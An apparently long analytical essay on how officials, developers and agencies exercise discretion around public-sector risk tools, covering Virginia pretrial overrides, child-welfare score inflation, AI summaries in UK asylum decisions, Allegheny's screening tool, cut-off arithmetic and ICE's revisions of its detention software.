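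The size of the gap is unknown because Riley did not measure how often officers did any of this. The people who agreed to talk may also be unusual. In the first phase, Riley approached places that had won grants to reduce their jail populations, and the study includes no officers from 13 of Virginia's 35 agencies. Not every officer wanted the freedom. One believed that nobody should override the tool, while another overrode it so often that the state questioned him, though it never sanctioned him. An override only changes what the judge reads, so even a complete count would not show how many defendants went home or stayed in jail because of the officer.

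### Taking the choice away

Kentucky has standardised the score further than Virginia. Staff in state-run call centres calculate the Public Safety Assessment without an interview, which makes them easier to train and supervise. They first check whether a defendant qualifies for release under a fixed protocol, and telephone a judge about everyone else (Kentucky Court of Justice, 2026). But officers also write investigative reports on a defendant's finances, past conduct and drug use, and Riley points out that they can persuade a judge through what they emphasise. In another jurisdiction with no formal override policy, the head of pretrial services brought cake to the judges' meetings and arranged for her supervisors' narratives to be included in the case papers.

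Virginia is now replacing both its instrument and its matrix. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Report on Pretrial Services Agencies* (2025) sets out a plan to use the Public Safety Assessment statewide by the end of 2028. Officers still used the old instrument for about 36,700 of the 42,270 investigations they completed in fiscal year 2025. In the three pilot areas, officers now assess nearly 100% of eligible defendants, whereas they previously missed some. Jail staff there can no longer prevent a score by reporting that a defendant refused to talk.

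Under the new system, a judge will decide on release first, and a new matrix will then suggest conditions. The system will not recommend release or detention, so officers will have no such recommendation to override and there will be no override rate. But state law still requires officers to interview defendants and give the court a report with recommendations. An officer who wants a heroin user kept in jail may still be able to argue for it, and nobody will be able to compare that advice with a matrix recommendation.

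### Four tools in one child-welfare agency

Child-welfare workers also change what they enter, and at one agency this depended heavily on what a score led to. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2021) describes the agency, which serves about 900 families in the American Midwest. Over eight months, the researchers observed 55 meetings and interviewed 20 staff about four tools, most of them closer to scored questionnaires than to machine learning.

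Their framework divides such a system into three parts, with three dimensions each. Human discretion covers professional expertise, value judgments and rules of thumb. Bureaucratic processes cover resources, the law, and training and administration. The algorithmic part covers the data, the type of support the tool gives and the uncertainty of the outcome. For each tool, they counted how many interviewees described a good or bad effect on each dimension.

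The first tool, Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths, measures a foster child's mental health needs. The state also uses it to set foster parents' pay, which rises with the child's needs. Eighteen of the 20 interviewees complained that it left no room for discretion. Caseworkers got round this by raising a child's scores until the payment satisfied the foster parents, who might otherwise have ended the placement. Honest scoring would have penalised good care, because foster parents whose child recovered would be paid less after the next six-monthly assessment. New caseworkers learned from colleagues to raise scores.

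Saxena and colleagues treat this gaming as the caseworkers' way of exercising discretion. Under the narrower definition of discretion, it is rule-breaking, like the suspiciously low burglary values in Washington, although it gives caseworkers real authority over the payment. It also undermines the tool's original purpose, because anyone who later consults the scores may think the child is in worse health than they are.

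A second tool lists warning signs of sex trafficking. Staff must refer a child to a specialist team if they find three lesser signs or one serious sign. Thirteen interviewees said the tool had alerted them to signs they had not considered, but 15 objected to the compulsory referral. One case manager had a teenage client with a long-term boyfriend, and colleagues who looked at the checklist asked whether the boyfriend was her pimp. A referral would have replaced the case manager, whom the girl trusted. A supervisor on the specialist team complained of a flood of unnecessary cases.

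Staff much preferred Seven Essential Ingredients, which the agency had developed itself. A team discusses and scores seven aspects of a child's trauma and care, then plans what to do. The scores do not automatically trigger a payment or referral. Seventeen interviewees liked it because it left them free to think of solutions together, though 11 said it added to their work. Managers had refused to combine the seven scores into one index because they expected staff to manipulate it.

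The Legal Permanency Status tool rates a child's placement as good, fair or poor, but judges and lawyers control whether the placement becomes permanent. Saxena and colleagues saw staff use the tool at 40 meetings, and at 35 of them staff left it until the end. One supervisor let the consultants score placements however they liked.

Staff therefore had the strongest reason to alter a score when it triggered a payment, and they treated the form as paperwork when they could do little to change the outcome. The pretrial officer who went back and changed doubtful answers likewise did so for defendants near a cut-off. But 20 people at one agency are a small sample, and caseworkers may well prefer a tool that leaves them more discretion even if another would serve children better.

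### When the software writes the summary

In Virginia and in the child-welfare agency, people supply the facts and a tool turns them into a score. Language-model assistants can reverse these roles, with software selecting and wording the facts and an official judging them.

The British Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) assesses a tool that summarises asylum interviews, whose transcripts can exceed 50 pages. Officials who received a summary took an average of 23 minutes (32%) less to review the transcript than a comparison group. Quality checks on a sample of decisions gave similar results for both groups, and none of the officials interviewed thought the summary had influenced them.

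The trial is weak evidence about discretion. Technical specialists read every summary beforehand and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete, so the trial could not show what officials do with a bad summary. Officials who rely on a summary also can't report how an omission affected their decision. To keep the pilot simple, the designers left out references to the transcript, so anyone who doubted a sentence had to search for its source. Among users, 23% were not fully confident in what they read.

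The Home Office also tested an assistant that searched for information on conditions in asylum seekers' home countries. It gave references with its answers, and officials had to open the full document before relying on it. Officials still saved 37 minutes per case. The task was different, but the result suggests that an assistant can save time without making its answers hard to check.

*Asylum* (Norris, 2026), a ministerial answer to Parliament, states that officials must read all the evidence in a claim and cannot use the summary tool to decide it. Officials who read all the evidence can notice what the summary lacks. However, the time saved was in reviewing transcripts, so some officials may have read them less closely. The Home Office had not yet put the tool into operational use at the time of another ministerial answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*.

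British social workers already use language models to turn recorded conversations into case notes. In 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, interviewed 39 social workers and managers at 17 councils, according to CASCAIDr (2026), an advice organisation for adult social care. An extract in *Scribe and Prejudice* (Parker, 2026), written for the Probation Institute, reports that social workers take full responsibility for these documents but disagree widely about how reliable the tools are and what human oversight involves. Parker expects the tools to give social workers more time with people but warns of serious consequences if nobody reviews the output properly.

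A social worker who attended the conversation can correct the draft from memory, at least for a few days. A manager who later uses the file to decide what support to fund wasn't there. If the draft left out a daughter's remark that her father had stopped eating, the manager may refuse the support without knowing she said it.

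## Choices made while a system is being built

The officials in Virginia and the Midwest who adjusted their answers used forms, points and cut-offs that other people had chosen. The law usually allows several such choices, so system builders exercise discretion even when they consider the work purely technical.

### The goal and the outcome that stands for it

*Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) describes how staff at an American company, called CarCorp in the paper, changed what they were trying to predict. CarCorp sells car dealers the details of people with poor credit who need a loan to buy a car. A manager wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads so that dealers would keep buying them. Some colleagues thought quality depended on the person's salary, while others thought it depended on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They settled on whether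 the dealer could finance the purchase.

To predict that, CarCorp needed the dealers' past decisions, and few dealers shared them. It had approximate credit scores for about 10% of its leads, and its analysts believed, partly from word of mouth, that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances. The task became predicting whether a person's score was above 500. The models did little better than chance for people with scores near 500, and the company eventually halted the project.

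The two versions would have treated borrowers differently. Matching people with the dealers most likely to lend to them would have given almost everyone some chance, but it could also have repeated the dealers' existing prejudices. Under the credit-score version, someone with a score of 480 might never have reached a dealer, even one who had lent to similar people before. Passi and Barocas report that nobody explicitly debated the ethics of this. The staff switched because they lacked the data for their first idea.

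The choice of which outcome to predict can also determine who faces a tax audit. Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, used data from the US Internal Revenue Service's random audits of about 71,900 taxpayers to compare models that predict whether someone has understated their tax by more than $200 with models that predict the amount. Suppose one taxpayer has an 80% chance of owing an extra $500, and another has a 30% chance of owing an extra $20,000. The first is more likely to have misreported, but the expected amount owed is $400 for the first and $6,000 for the second. In the real data, predicting the amount moved audits substantially towards people with high incomes and raised more revenue. Making the yes-or-no model more flexible improved its accuracy but moved audits from high to middle incomes.

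Both kinds of model are meant to recover unpaid tax. The IRS could instead seek the best return per dollar spent on audits. If a postal audit of the first taxpayer costs $10 and a full examination of the second costs $300, the expected returns are $40 and $20 per dollar, so the first taxpayer is again the better target. Black and colleagues found that fully pursuing this goal would concentrate audits almost entirely on people with lower incomes.

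A goal can produce racial differences even if nobody uses race. The IRS does not observe taxpayers' race, but Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, estimate that it audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. They attribute much of the gap among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, which supports low-paid workers, to a policy of prioritizing overclaimed refundable credits over other unpaid tax. If the IRS targeted all underreported tax while auditing the same number of claimants, a smaller share of audited taxpayers would be Black and the IRS would detect more noncompliance, though each audit would cost more.

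In child protection, the outcome that matters most is hard to observe. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help staff decide which reports of possible child neglect to investigate. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) report in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* that the first version combined two models. One predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years, and the other whether somebody would report the child again. The developers dropped the second model, partly because repeated calls might come from a custody dispute, and partly because reports were the stage at which Black children were most overrepresented.

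Foster care is also an imperfect outcome, because it depends on what the agency and the court decide, so the developers compared the scores with hospital records. Children with high-risk referrals had 1.46 times the odds of a hospital visit for an abusive injury. The ratio was 1.23 for Black children and 1.60 for others. As a check, the developers also compared the scores with cancer visits, which an abuse score should not predict. They found no clear link for children overall, but non-Black children with high-risk referrals had 1.68 times the odds of a cancer visit. The scores probably contain information about harm, but part of their link with hospital visits may have another cause.

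The county could also have chosen a different goal. Researchers have repeatedly found that child-welfare tools focus on the risk of maltreatment and overlook family strengths, according to *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026). A tool that predicted which kind of help would work for a family would need different data and might lead to a different conversation with the parents.

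### Past cases and permitted facts

Veale, Van Kleek and Binns (2018) interviewed 27 people who worked on public-sector models in five countries for *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support in High-Stakes Public Sector Decision-Making*. One police modeller was trying to predict human trafficking from very few recorded cases. After a tip-off, officers investigated car washes and found some cases there. The model then predicted trafficking only at car washes, because that was where officers had looked.

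The Allegheny developers had 82,211 records of children reported to the county, but they built the model from the 45,801 that staff had chosen to investigate. Earlier call screeners' discretion therefore determined which families the model learned from. The training data contained no direct evidence about what happened to the others.

Builders also decide whether one model suits everyone. In 2002 the US Department of Agriculture barred several shops that served East African Muslims from accepting food stamps, because a computer system had flagged their transactions as suspicious. *Procurement as Policy* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2019) explains that the customers often shopped in groups, ordered meat by dollar amount and sometimes bought a whole goat. These habits produced the large, closely spaced, round-number payments that the system flagged as signs of fraud.

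Builders may prefer not to use a variable even when it is lawful and predictive. A tax modeller told Veale and colleagues that the agency kept an informal list of variables to leave out, including age and location, although the law allowed both. A police contractor built models with and without sensitive variables and let the client decide whether the gain in accuracy justified using them.

*The Devil is in the Details*, an audit by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), applies a similar test to Allegheny's tool. Among reported households, 27% of Black households and 9% of others had a member with a juvenile probation record. The ACLU retrained the model without these records and measured the probability that it would rank a child who later entered foster care above one who did not. This probability fell only from 0.739 to 0.737, where 0.5 would be chance. Removing the records would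 have reduced the percentage of affected families labeled high-risk by over 10%. The two models are almost equally accurate, so someone has to decide whether a relative's old record should count against a family.

### The cut-off

Suppose a fraud model scores 1,000 benefit claims, giving 600 a 10% risk of fraud, 300 a 30% risk and 100 a 60% risk. If its estimates are correct on average, the three groups contain 60, 90 and 60 fraudulent claims, or 210 in all.

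| Cut-off | Claims flagged | Fraudulent claims flagged | Honest claims flagged | Fraudulent claims missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 400 | 150 | 250 | 60 |
| 50% | 100 | 60 | 40 | 150 |

Lowering the cut-off from 50% to 20% catches 90 more fraudulent claims and flags 210 more honest ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how bad each mistake is, which the model does not estimate.

Let *F* be the cost of a false flag and *M* the cost of a miss, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. If a claim has probability *p* of being fraudulent, flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, because the flag is a mistake only if the claim is honest. Leaving it alone has an expected cost of *pM*. Flagging is cheaper when *pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, which rearranges to *p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*). The best cut-off is therefore:

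*t* = *F*/(*F* + *M*)

Choosing a cut-off of 20% treats a miss as four times as serious as a false flag, since 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. Choosing 50% treats them as equally serious. If a false flag counts as one point and a miss as four, the lower cut-off in this example totals 250 + (4 × 60) = 490 points, and the higher one totals 40 + (4 × 150) = 640. If both mistakes count as one point, the totals are 310 and 190, so the higher cut-off is better.

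A manager who picks a cut-off because it looks sensible has still judged how much worse a miss is than a false flag, though the exact ratio can't always be worked out from the result. Here, any cut-off between 10% and 30% flags the same 400 claims. The choice between the two rows of the table depends only on whether a miss is worse than about 2.3 false flags (210 divided by 90).

The formula also assumes that the probabilities are accurate and that all false flags do equal harm. A flag that leads to a telephone call harms an honest claimant much less than one that stops the rent money, so the same model may need a different cut-off for each action. A staff shortage can also override the calculation. According to Black and colleagues, the IRS audited an average of 0.644% of returns between 2010 and 2014. Under a limit like that, whoever sets the audit budget also largely sets the cut-off.

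Sometimes the cut-off is the manufacturer's default. Mulligan and Bamberger describe Amazon's Rekognition, face-recognition software that came with a confidence threshold of 80%. Its guide suggested that level for an app that sorts family photographs but recommended at least 99% for many police uses. When ACLU researchers used the default, the software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with people in a database of arrests, and a disproportionate number of those members were African-American or Latino. The threshold is a level of similarity between two faces, not a probability that they belong to the same person. A police force would therefore have to test how often matches at a given level are right before it could use the formula.

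### From the score to the screen

Allegheny's scores run from 1 to 20, and each covers about 5% of the child records in the developers' data. Written rules turn these scores into default actions. The version that Vaithianathan and colleagues describe had three categories:

| Highest score and ages of the children | Default action | What the call screener saw | Share of referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
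| Above 17, with a child aged 16 or under | Investigate, unless a supervisor overrides this in writing | A high-risk label | 24% |
| Below 11, with every child aged 12 or over | Do not investigate | A low-risk label and a recommendation | 4% |
| All other cases | None; staff have full discretion | The score, on a bar from green to red | 72% |

The age limits are policy choices added to the prediction. A score of 18 led to an investigation by default if the family had a 15-year-old, but not if its only child was 17.

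The screen also combined the children into a single result. The ACLU imagines a report about a five-year-old with a score of 5, whose siblings aged 10 and 15 have scores of 10 and 18. The call screener would see only that the family was high risk. The ACLU calculated that under a later version of the rules, 33% of Black households and 20% of others would have received this label, and differences in household size did not explain the gap. The developers had mostly tested their model on individual children, so their accuracy figures did not measure how accurate the household label was. The label could also make the risk seem more certain than it was, since even children with the maximum score entered foster care less than half the time.

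Builders may deliberately hide information from staff. One tax agency in Veale and colleagues' study told its auditors what a model was designed to detect but did not show them the risk indicators for each taxpayer. The agency worried that auditors would follow the indicators instead of the model's overall result. Hiding the indicators may prevent one kind of bias, but it also makes auditors less likely to notice when a flag is based on a mistake.

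The same cut-off has different effects depending on whether the software or an official makes the decision. In the fraud example, software that automatically stops payment at a cut-off of 20% stops all 300 claims in the middle group, including 210 honest ones. An official who sees the flags before deciding can clear the honest claimants, but must find grounds for rejecting each flag and perhaps write down a reason. At a cut-off of 50%, the automated system pays all 300 claims, and an official would have to find the 90 fraudulent ones without any flags. Officials who have time to investigate therefore have a better chance of correcting a cut-off that is too low than one that is too high.

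### Who makes these choices

Agencies often buy their systems, and Mulligan and Bamberger argue that doing so hands policy choices to the vendor. Procurement rules mainly concern matters such as price and fair competition between bidders. American federal law exempts contracts from the public notice and comment that agencies must usually allow before they make rules. An agency that buys a system can therefore adopt a policy that it would have had to explain and defend as a regulation.

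Mulligan and Bamberger's main example is COMPAS, software that Wisconsin courts used at sentencing to assess the risk of reoffending. A defendant named Loomis challenged it, partly because it used gender. In 2017 the federal government's lawyers agreed that using gender in such assessments raised a serious constitutional question, but they opposed a Supreme Court hearing because it was unclear how COMPAS used it. Mulligan and Bamberger conclude that Wisconsin had left that choice to the vendor. They also cite Brauneis and Goodman, who requested records about six algorithmic programs from 42 agencies in 23 states. Only Allegheny County supplied both its algorithm and substantial detail about its development. Most of the agencies had no record of what problem the model was supposed to solve.

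Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to treat important design choices as policymaking, which would mean recording their reasons, involving the public and getting help from shared teams of technical experts. They also propose software that shows staff which settings involve value judgments and lets them contest those settings. Changing formal procurement would not be enough, however. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024), a study of seven American local governments, found that they acquired most AI tools in other ways, such as through purchasing cards, free subscriptions and donations.

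Agencies that build their own tools may not consult widely either. Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Up Public Sector AI*, interviewed 16 people at three American agencies. The agencies usually brought in frontline workers to try out a tool that already existed, too late to influence what the model predicted or whether staff could use discretion in applying it. One worker said that colleagues had taken part in a pilot without really evaluating the tool, perhaps because they were busy or didn't want to offend the developers. Leaders and developers often attributed staff objections to a poor understanding of algorithms, but the frontline workers were worried about inconsistent data and the extra work of entering it.

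People outside the agencies had even less influence. Some staff wanted to involve the communities they served but did not know whom to approach or how to organise it. But one agency got advice from a committee that included parent advocates and people who had been in foster care. A council member in a city government that bought its software noticed that a tool for assessing roads favoured investment in wealthy neighbourhoods. The vendor refused to explain the scores, saying they were "proprietary".

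A single senior person could still stop a project. One director, who belonged to a minority and had been a teenage parent, wondered how a child-maltreatment tool would have scored their own family, and the agency never deployed the tool. The manager who told this story thought it would have rated the family as very low risk. Only three of the 19 agencies that Kawakami and colleagues approached took part, and only four interviewees were frontline workers or their leaders. The study can describe how agencies exclude people, but it can't establish how common this is.

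### Inspecting the choices

Written rules and tested models have an important advantage over individual judgment because outsiders can inspect them. The ACLU could remove juvenile probation records from Allegheny's model and measure the difference. A call screener can't repeat several years of decisions while ignoring one fact about each family, and may not even know how much that fact mattered. Inspection can also reveal a bad rule before it affects anybody, whereas a pattern in individual decisions becomes visible only after many people have made them.

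Allegheny County also shows that an agency can use outside developers and still oversee the design. The county's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, a public description of the system, records a competitive search for developers, an ethical review and independent evaluations. In the county's *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2019), officials agreed with the reviewers that it would be ethically problematic not to use the most accurate measure of risk. The county's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023) reports that racial differences in outcomes shrank after the county introduced the tool and changed related policies. This result is compatible with the ACLU's findings about unequal labels, because the evaluation measured what happened to families after staff had made their decisions. Some of the improvement may have come from the policy changes rather than the tool.

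The argument from inspection depends on access, which most agencies in Brauneis and Goodman's study could not provide. Testing can also miss errors if the outcome used for comparison is itself wrong. If a court mistakenly removed a child from home, an evaluation based on removals would count a high score for that child as a success.

Even full access may not reveal why builders made a particular choice. The developers of the first Allegheny tool had to set a threshold for which variables to keep. In a footnote that the ACLU quotes, they called their choice "rather arbitrary" and said they had found it by trial and error. The threshold could have determined whether a family's history of claiming benefits counted towards its score.

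## Choices made after a system is in use

In *The Bureaucratic Phenomenon* (1964), the sociologist Michel Crozier described the factories of a state-owned French industrial monopoly. Rules covered almost everything that happened there, but nobody could write a rule for when a machine would break down or how to fix it. Crozier found that this gave the maintenance workers unusual power, because only they knew how to repair the machines. As long as they appeared to respect the formal rules, they could decide how and when to do a repair, and managers who wanted production to resume depended on them.

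Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues (2020), in *Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems*, apply this finding to software. They argue that discretion remains after automation and is concentrated wherever people are uncertain about how the system operates. By uncertainty they mean events that nobody can predict or assign a probability to. A kind of income that the form's designers didn't anticipate is an uncertainty, whereas a 30% chance of fraud is a risk. Somebody has to decide how to treat that income, and that person gains some control over the result.

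Who gains control depends on whether the organisation uses the algorithm to support decisions or to make them. If it supports a decision, people still have to interpret its output, so power goes to those whose training or position entitles them to do so. American judges could ignore or openly criticise risk scores, partly because the courts had no tradition of treating such scores as evidence. If the algorithm makes the decision, nobody interprets its output, and discretion moves to the people who develop and maintain the system.

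Pääkkönen and colleagues use "maintenance" broadly enough to include data collection. In one of their cases, a Los Angeles system ranked homeless people for housing from their answers to a survey, and staff at different agencies recorded the answers differently, partly according to the applicant's attitude. But a programmer who redefines a survey question changes every later ranking, while a clerk who records one answer generously changes the result for one person, as the Virginia officers did when they adjusted an answer about employment.

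### Developers, analysts and old code

The agency that collects Dutch traffic fines has a small group of developers whose job is to think of changes to its software. Zouridis and colleagues report that the agency houses them in a separate building, within walking distance of the main operation, and lets them pursue their own ideas. They sometimes propose new applications or small refinements, and the managers decide which to adopt. The developers have no formal authority, but in practice they steer much of how the software develops.

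The developers' position resembles that of the subordinate in Aghion and Tirole's model. A manager can refuse any proposal, but one who can't read the code must rely largely on the developers' account of it, and never hears about the ideas they chose not to propose. Dutch agencies began working this way after several large IT projects failed at great expense, which led to a parliamentary inquiry. Mistakes in small changes cost less, but such changes may also seem too minor for a minister to examine, even when twenty of them together amount to a new policy.

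Developers also propose links between agencies' systems. They work out which data to exchange and which loopholes in the legislation are acceptable or need repair. A link becomes hard to alter once other agencies depend on it, because a disruption in one organisation can stop work in another. For example, a developer who wanted to change how the tax authority records income would have to consider every benefits agency that looks up the figure.

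Data analysts search the software's records for patterns without changing the software. At the Dutch tax authority, they help distinguish common mistakes from possible fraud and pick out taxpayers who seem so unlikely to cheat that they can go through a "green lane". The fines agency uses similar analyses to decide which debts are worth a debt collector's time.

An analyst still has to decide what a pattern means. Zouridis and colleagues cite an OECD list of data that tax authorities could use, which includes the time a person takes to complete a return. Suppose that returns completed slowly contain more errors. An analyst could treat slowness as a warning sign and suggest more inspections, or conclude that the form is confusing and suggest rewriting it. The correlation would support either proposal. Managers' formal approval is required, but they may see only one of the two proposals.

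One Dutch scheme, System Risk Indication, did restrict analysts. Agencies could request a search for fraud across their combined files, but a separate national agency linked and encrypted the records. The social affairs ministry assessed any matches before passing them on. Zouridis and colleagues thought analysts still had considerable latitude.

Uncertainty gives power only to people who can do something about it. Crozier's maintenance workers could repair their machines, but the IT experts could not isolate the decision rules in the old Dutch benefit and tax systems. This kind of uncertainty may give nobody any discretion. A programmer who can't find a rule can't choose to change it, and a manager who orders a change can't be sure what else it will affect. The easiest solution is often to add another rule on top, which makes the rules harder to find next time.

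### Revising a detention tool

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has repeatedly revised the software that recommends whether to detain people it is trying to deport. In *Manipulating Risk*, Evans and Koulish (2020) reconstructed these changes from documents they obtained through more than six years of information requests, appeals and litigation. ICE introduced the software, the Risk Classification Assessment, in 2012. An officer enters a person's history, and the software scores the person's danger to the public and risk of absconding, then combines the two scores into a recommendation. A supervisor can override the recommendation but must give a reason.

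The table shows the recommendations for people whom the law did not require ICE to detain and who had no earlier removal order. "Bond" means the person could pay a deposit to be released, and "supervisor" means the software made no recommendation.

| Danger to the public | Flight risk | From July 2012 | From January 2014 | From February 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Release | Release | Release |
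| Low | Medium | Supervisor | Release | Supervisor |
| Low | High | Detain, with bond | Supervisor | Supervisor |
| Medium | Low | Supervisor | Supervisor | Supervisor |
| Medium | Medium | Supervisor | Supervisor | Detain |
| Medium | High | Detain, with bond | Detain, with bond | Detain |
| High | Low | Detain, with bond | Detain, with bond | Detain |
| High | Medium or high | Detain, with bond | Detain | Detain |

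By February 2013, supervisors were overriding a quarter of the recommendations. The most common reason was that the software recommended bond for people in expedited removal, a fast procedure without a court hearing, although the law required ICE to detain them. ICE corrected this fault within about six months. The second most common reason was a disagreement about policy. Some field offices never offered bond to anyone with a drink-driving arrest, while others set a standard bond of $25,000. ICE's headquarters could have told the stricter offices to follow the tool, but it accepted their practice and planned to change the scores if necessary.

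In January 2014 ICE lowered the cut-offs, so that a person counted as a medium danger from four points instead of five, and as a high danger from nine instead of twelve. It also changed the points for particular offences. ICE explained in a memo to field offices that the revision would bring the tool closer to the decisions staff were already making, and that supervisors would need to override it less often.

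Suppose a man with a low flight risk was convicted of possessing cocaine two years earlier. Under the original rules, the conviction added two points to his score, so he was rated a low danger and the software recommended release. A supervisor who detained him had to record an override and explain it. After January 2014, the same conviction added four points, so he was rated a medium danger and the software left the decision to the supervisor, who could detain him without recording an override or giving a reason.

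Some changes in the revision were more lenient. ICE reduced the points for petty theft, gave more weight to some family and community ties, and began recommending release for people with a low danger score and a medium flight risk. But Evans and Koulish found no sign that ICE based the changes to the danger scores on evidence about what people did after their release. They asked for the data behind the risk factors and weights but received none.

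Citing an official review, Boing Boing (2018) reports that the override rate fell from nearly 22% in the tool's first year to 7.6% after the 2014 changes. ICE had adjusted the software to agree with supervisors, so the drop does not show that they had learned to trust it. Koulish and Calvo (2021), in *The Human Factor*, also describe how officers' disagreement with the tool contributed to more punitive scoring rules.

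Overrides are still useful evidence for anyone revising a system, as the correction for expedited removal shows, but it is hard to tell whether they reflect a mistake in the software or a habit among the staff. The same difficulty arises when an agency retrains a machine-learning model. If the agency trains the model on officials' past decisions, it will learn to reproduce them, including the bad ones. If the agency uses missed hearings and new arrests instead, the model's recommendations may conflict with officials' decisions, but the data will include no such outcomes for people whom ICE kept in detention.

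### From risk to policy

In February 2015 ICE redesigned the flight-risk score to reflect the Obama administration's new enforcement priorities. Anyone who had entered without authorisation after 1 January 2014 received 14 points, and nine were enough for a high score. The score no longer added points for having fled after an earlier removal order or subtracted one for having a lawyer. Minor traffic offences stopped counting towards the assessment of danger, and the software stopped recommending bond for anyone.

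A government may decide to concentrate on recent arrivals. But a supervisor who saw "high flight risk" on the screen would reasonably think the person was likely to abscond, when the label might reflect only a date of entry. Supervisors could open the individual factors but did not have to. Because the software presented a priority as a prediction, they had less reason to ask whether the priority suited each case.

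The Trump administration went further in 2017. Reuters reported in 2018 that ICE had edited the tool so that it could no longer recommend release, according to The Intercept (2020). The Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, confirmed the change in a statement that Defense One (2018) quotes, and said it was meant to bring the process into line with an executive order on immigration enforcement. ICE staff could still override the software.

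The complaint in *New York Civil Liberties Union v. United States Immigration and Customs Enforcement* quotes a news report that the number of people without a criminal history whom ICE booked into detention tripled in 2017, to more than 43,000. That figure can't measure the effect of the software, because it also depends on how many people ICE arrested and includes the months before the change.

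Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, gives a much better estimate by comparing decisions just before and just after ICE made the change on 5 June 2017. A gradual trend in arrests or attitudes could not produce a sudden break on that date. The share of people ICE released, with or without bond, fell from around 10% to around 5%. Officers overrode recommendations to detain only slightly more often than before, and supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who chose release.

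The removal of the "release" recommendation may not be the main cause. Hausman notes that when the tool still recommended release, officers rejected well over half of those recommendations, but they almost never rejected a recommendation to detain. ICE also made the tool refer two-thirds fewer cases to a supervisor, and as a result it recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten. Evans and Koulish's figures suggest that this would matter because referrals and overrides had led to nearly all releases in the tool's early months, when the software recommended release for 0.8% of people and ICE released 10%. Hausman could not separate the effect of the new recommendations from that of changes to the flight-risk scores.

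Crozier's theory doesn't explain these revisions well, because ICE's managers didn't need a scarce skill to make them. The designers had made the scores, thresholds and recommendations easy to adjust. The managers already had formal authority over detention policy, and the software let them quickly apply a new policy in every field office. Supervisors kept the right to release people but used it less. It is less certain that the same would happen in a criminal court, since judges don't answer to the people who configure their software.

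### Blocking a line of reasoning

An agency can also change how staff reach and explain a decision without changing any recommendation. Examiners who make the first decision on American disability claims use a web application called the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool, or eCAT. It produces a document setting out why they allowed or denied the claim. According to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Social Security Administration’s Electronic Claims Analysis Tool* (2011), eCAT is meant to make sure that examiners consider all relevant policies, and every site except the Texas one had it by May 2011.

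The SSA Office of the Inspector General also wanted training to specify that examiners should use eCAT throughout a claim. An examiner who opens the program only to write up a finished decision has already done the reasoning without it. But if the examiner works through its screens from the beginning, their order and options can influence which arguments the examiner considers.

Talbert (2026), a data scientist and army officer, writes in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* that eCAT is mandatory for these first decisions and takes examiners through the five steps of the legal test. Talbert reports that the Social Security Administration reconfigured the program, in connection with version 9.0, to stop examiners from "inadvertently" using Rule 204.00 to direct a decision. The agency made this change without amending the regulation.

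The Social Security Administration's *The Medical-Vocational Guidelines* (2024) confirms that Rule 204.00 and three tables form a set of guidelines, published in 1979 to make decisions at the fifth step more consistent. The contents page of the agency's *Medical-Vocational Guidelines* also lists a manual section on using Rule 204.00 "as a Framework". Examiners use a rule as a framework when it guides their judgment without settling the claim. An archived agency instruction complicates the claim that everyone must use eCAT, because it told users of another system, DCPS, to record some of the same steps there.

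The change may therefore have prevented a mistake without removing any discretion. If examiners were allowed to use Rule 204.00 only as a framework, the program stopped them from doing something they were not allowed to do. The word "inadvertently" supports this reading. Talbert's wider concern is still reasonable, because the agency could use the same kind of setting to block a lawful argument. A judge who later read the examiner's explanation could ask why the examiner had rejected an argument, but would not know to ask about one the program never offered. Talbert argues that some such changes should go through the public procedure for making regulations.

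### Exceptions, repairs and retirement

Agencies with partly automated systems must decide which cases still need a person, and they can revise this decision later. The Social Security Administration uses what it calls Technology Assisted Adjudication for some online Medicare claims, and staff handle those the process cannot complete. The process at first covered claims from the first three months of a person's initial enrolment period, and the agency later extended it to the full seven months. In the message announcing the extension, the agency also told staff not to move a claim from one processing system to another unless a recognised exclusion applied. Both instructions reduced the number of claims that employees would consider individually, though many of those claims may have needed no judgment.

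Whether an agency fixes an error can depend on whom the error inconveniences. ICE quickly corrected the error over expedited removal because its own supervisors had to keep overriding the tool. But Evans and Koulish found that the software also wrongly classified people as subject to mandatory detention if they had removal charges related to domestic violence or protection orders, which Congress had excluded. ICE told these detainees that they were not entitled to have a judge review their detention, so they had to insist on a review anyway. Neither the detainees nor the judges saw the tool's results, and supervisors had no obvious reason to complain about the error.

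Frontline staff often correct a system's results without changing the software. The Midwestern caseworkers in Saxena and colleagues' study inflated children's scores, which solved the payment problem for one family at a time but left the formula unchanged and made its fault harder for anyone else to notice.

Managers who discover such a repair may respond by tightening the scoring rules. Crozier saw a similar response at a clerical agency in Paris, which enforced its rules more strictly in every crisis and so lowered morale further. Pääkkönen and colleagues warn that algorithms can create the same vicious circle, in which attempts to remove discretion only make it harder to see. They suggest, as an untested idea, recording who entered each answer so that analysts can look for differences between staff. Analysts could use these records to find where a form doesn't fit people's circumstances,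 but being recorded could also frighten caseworkers into entering an answer they know will harm a family.

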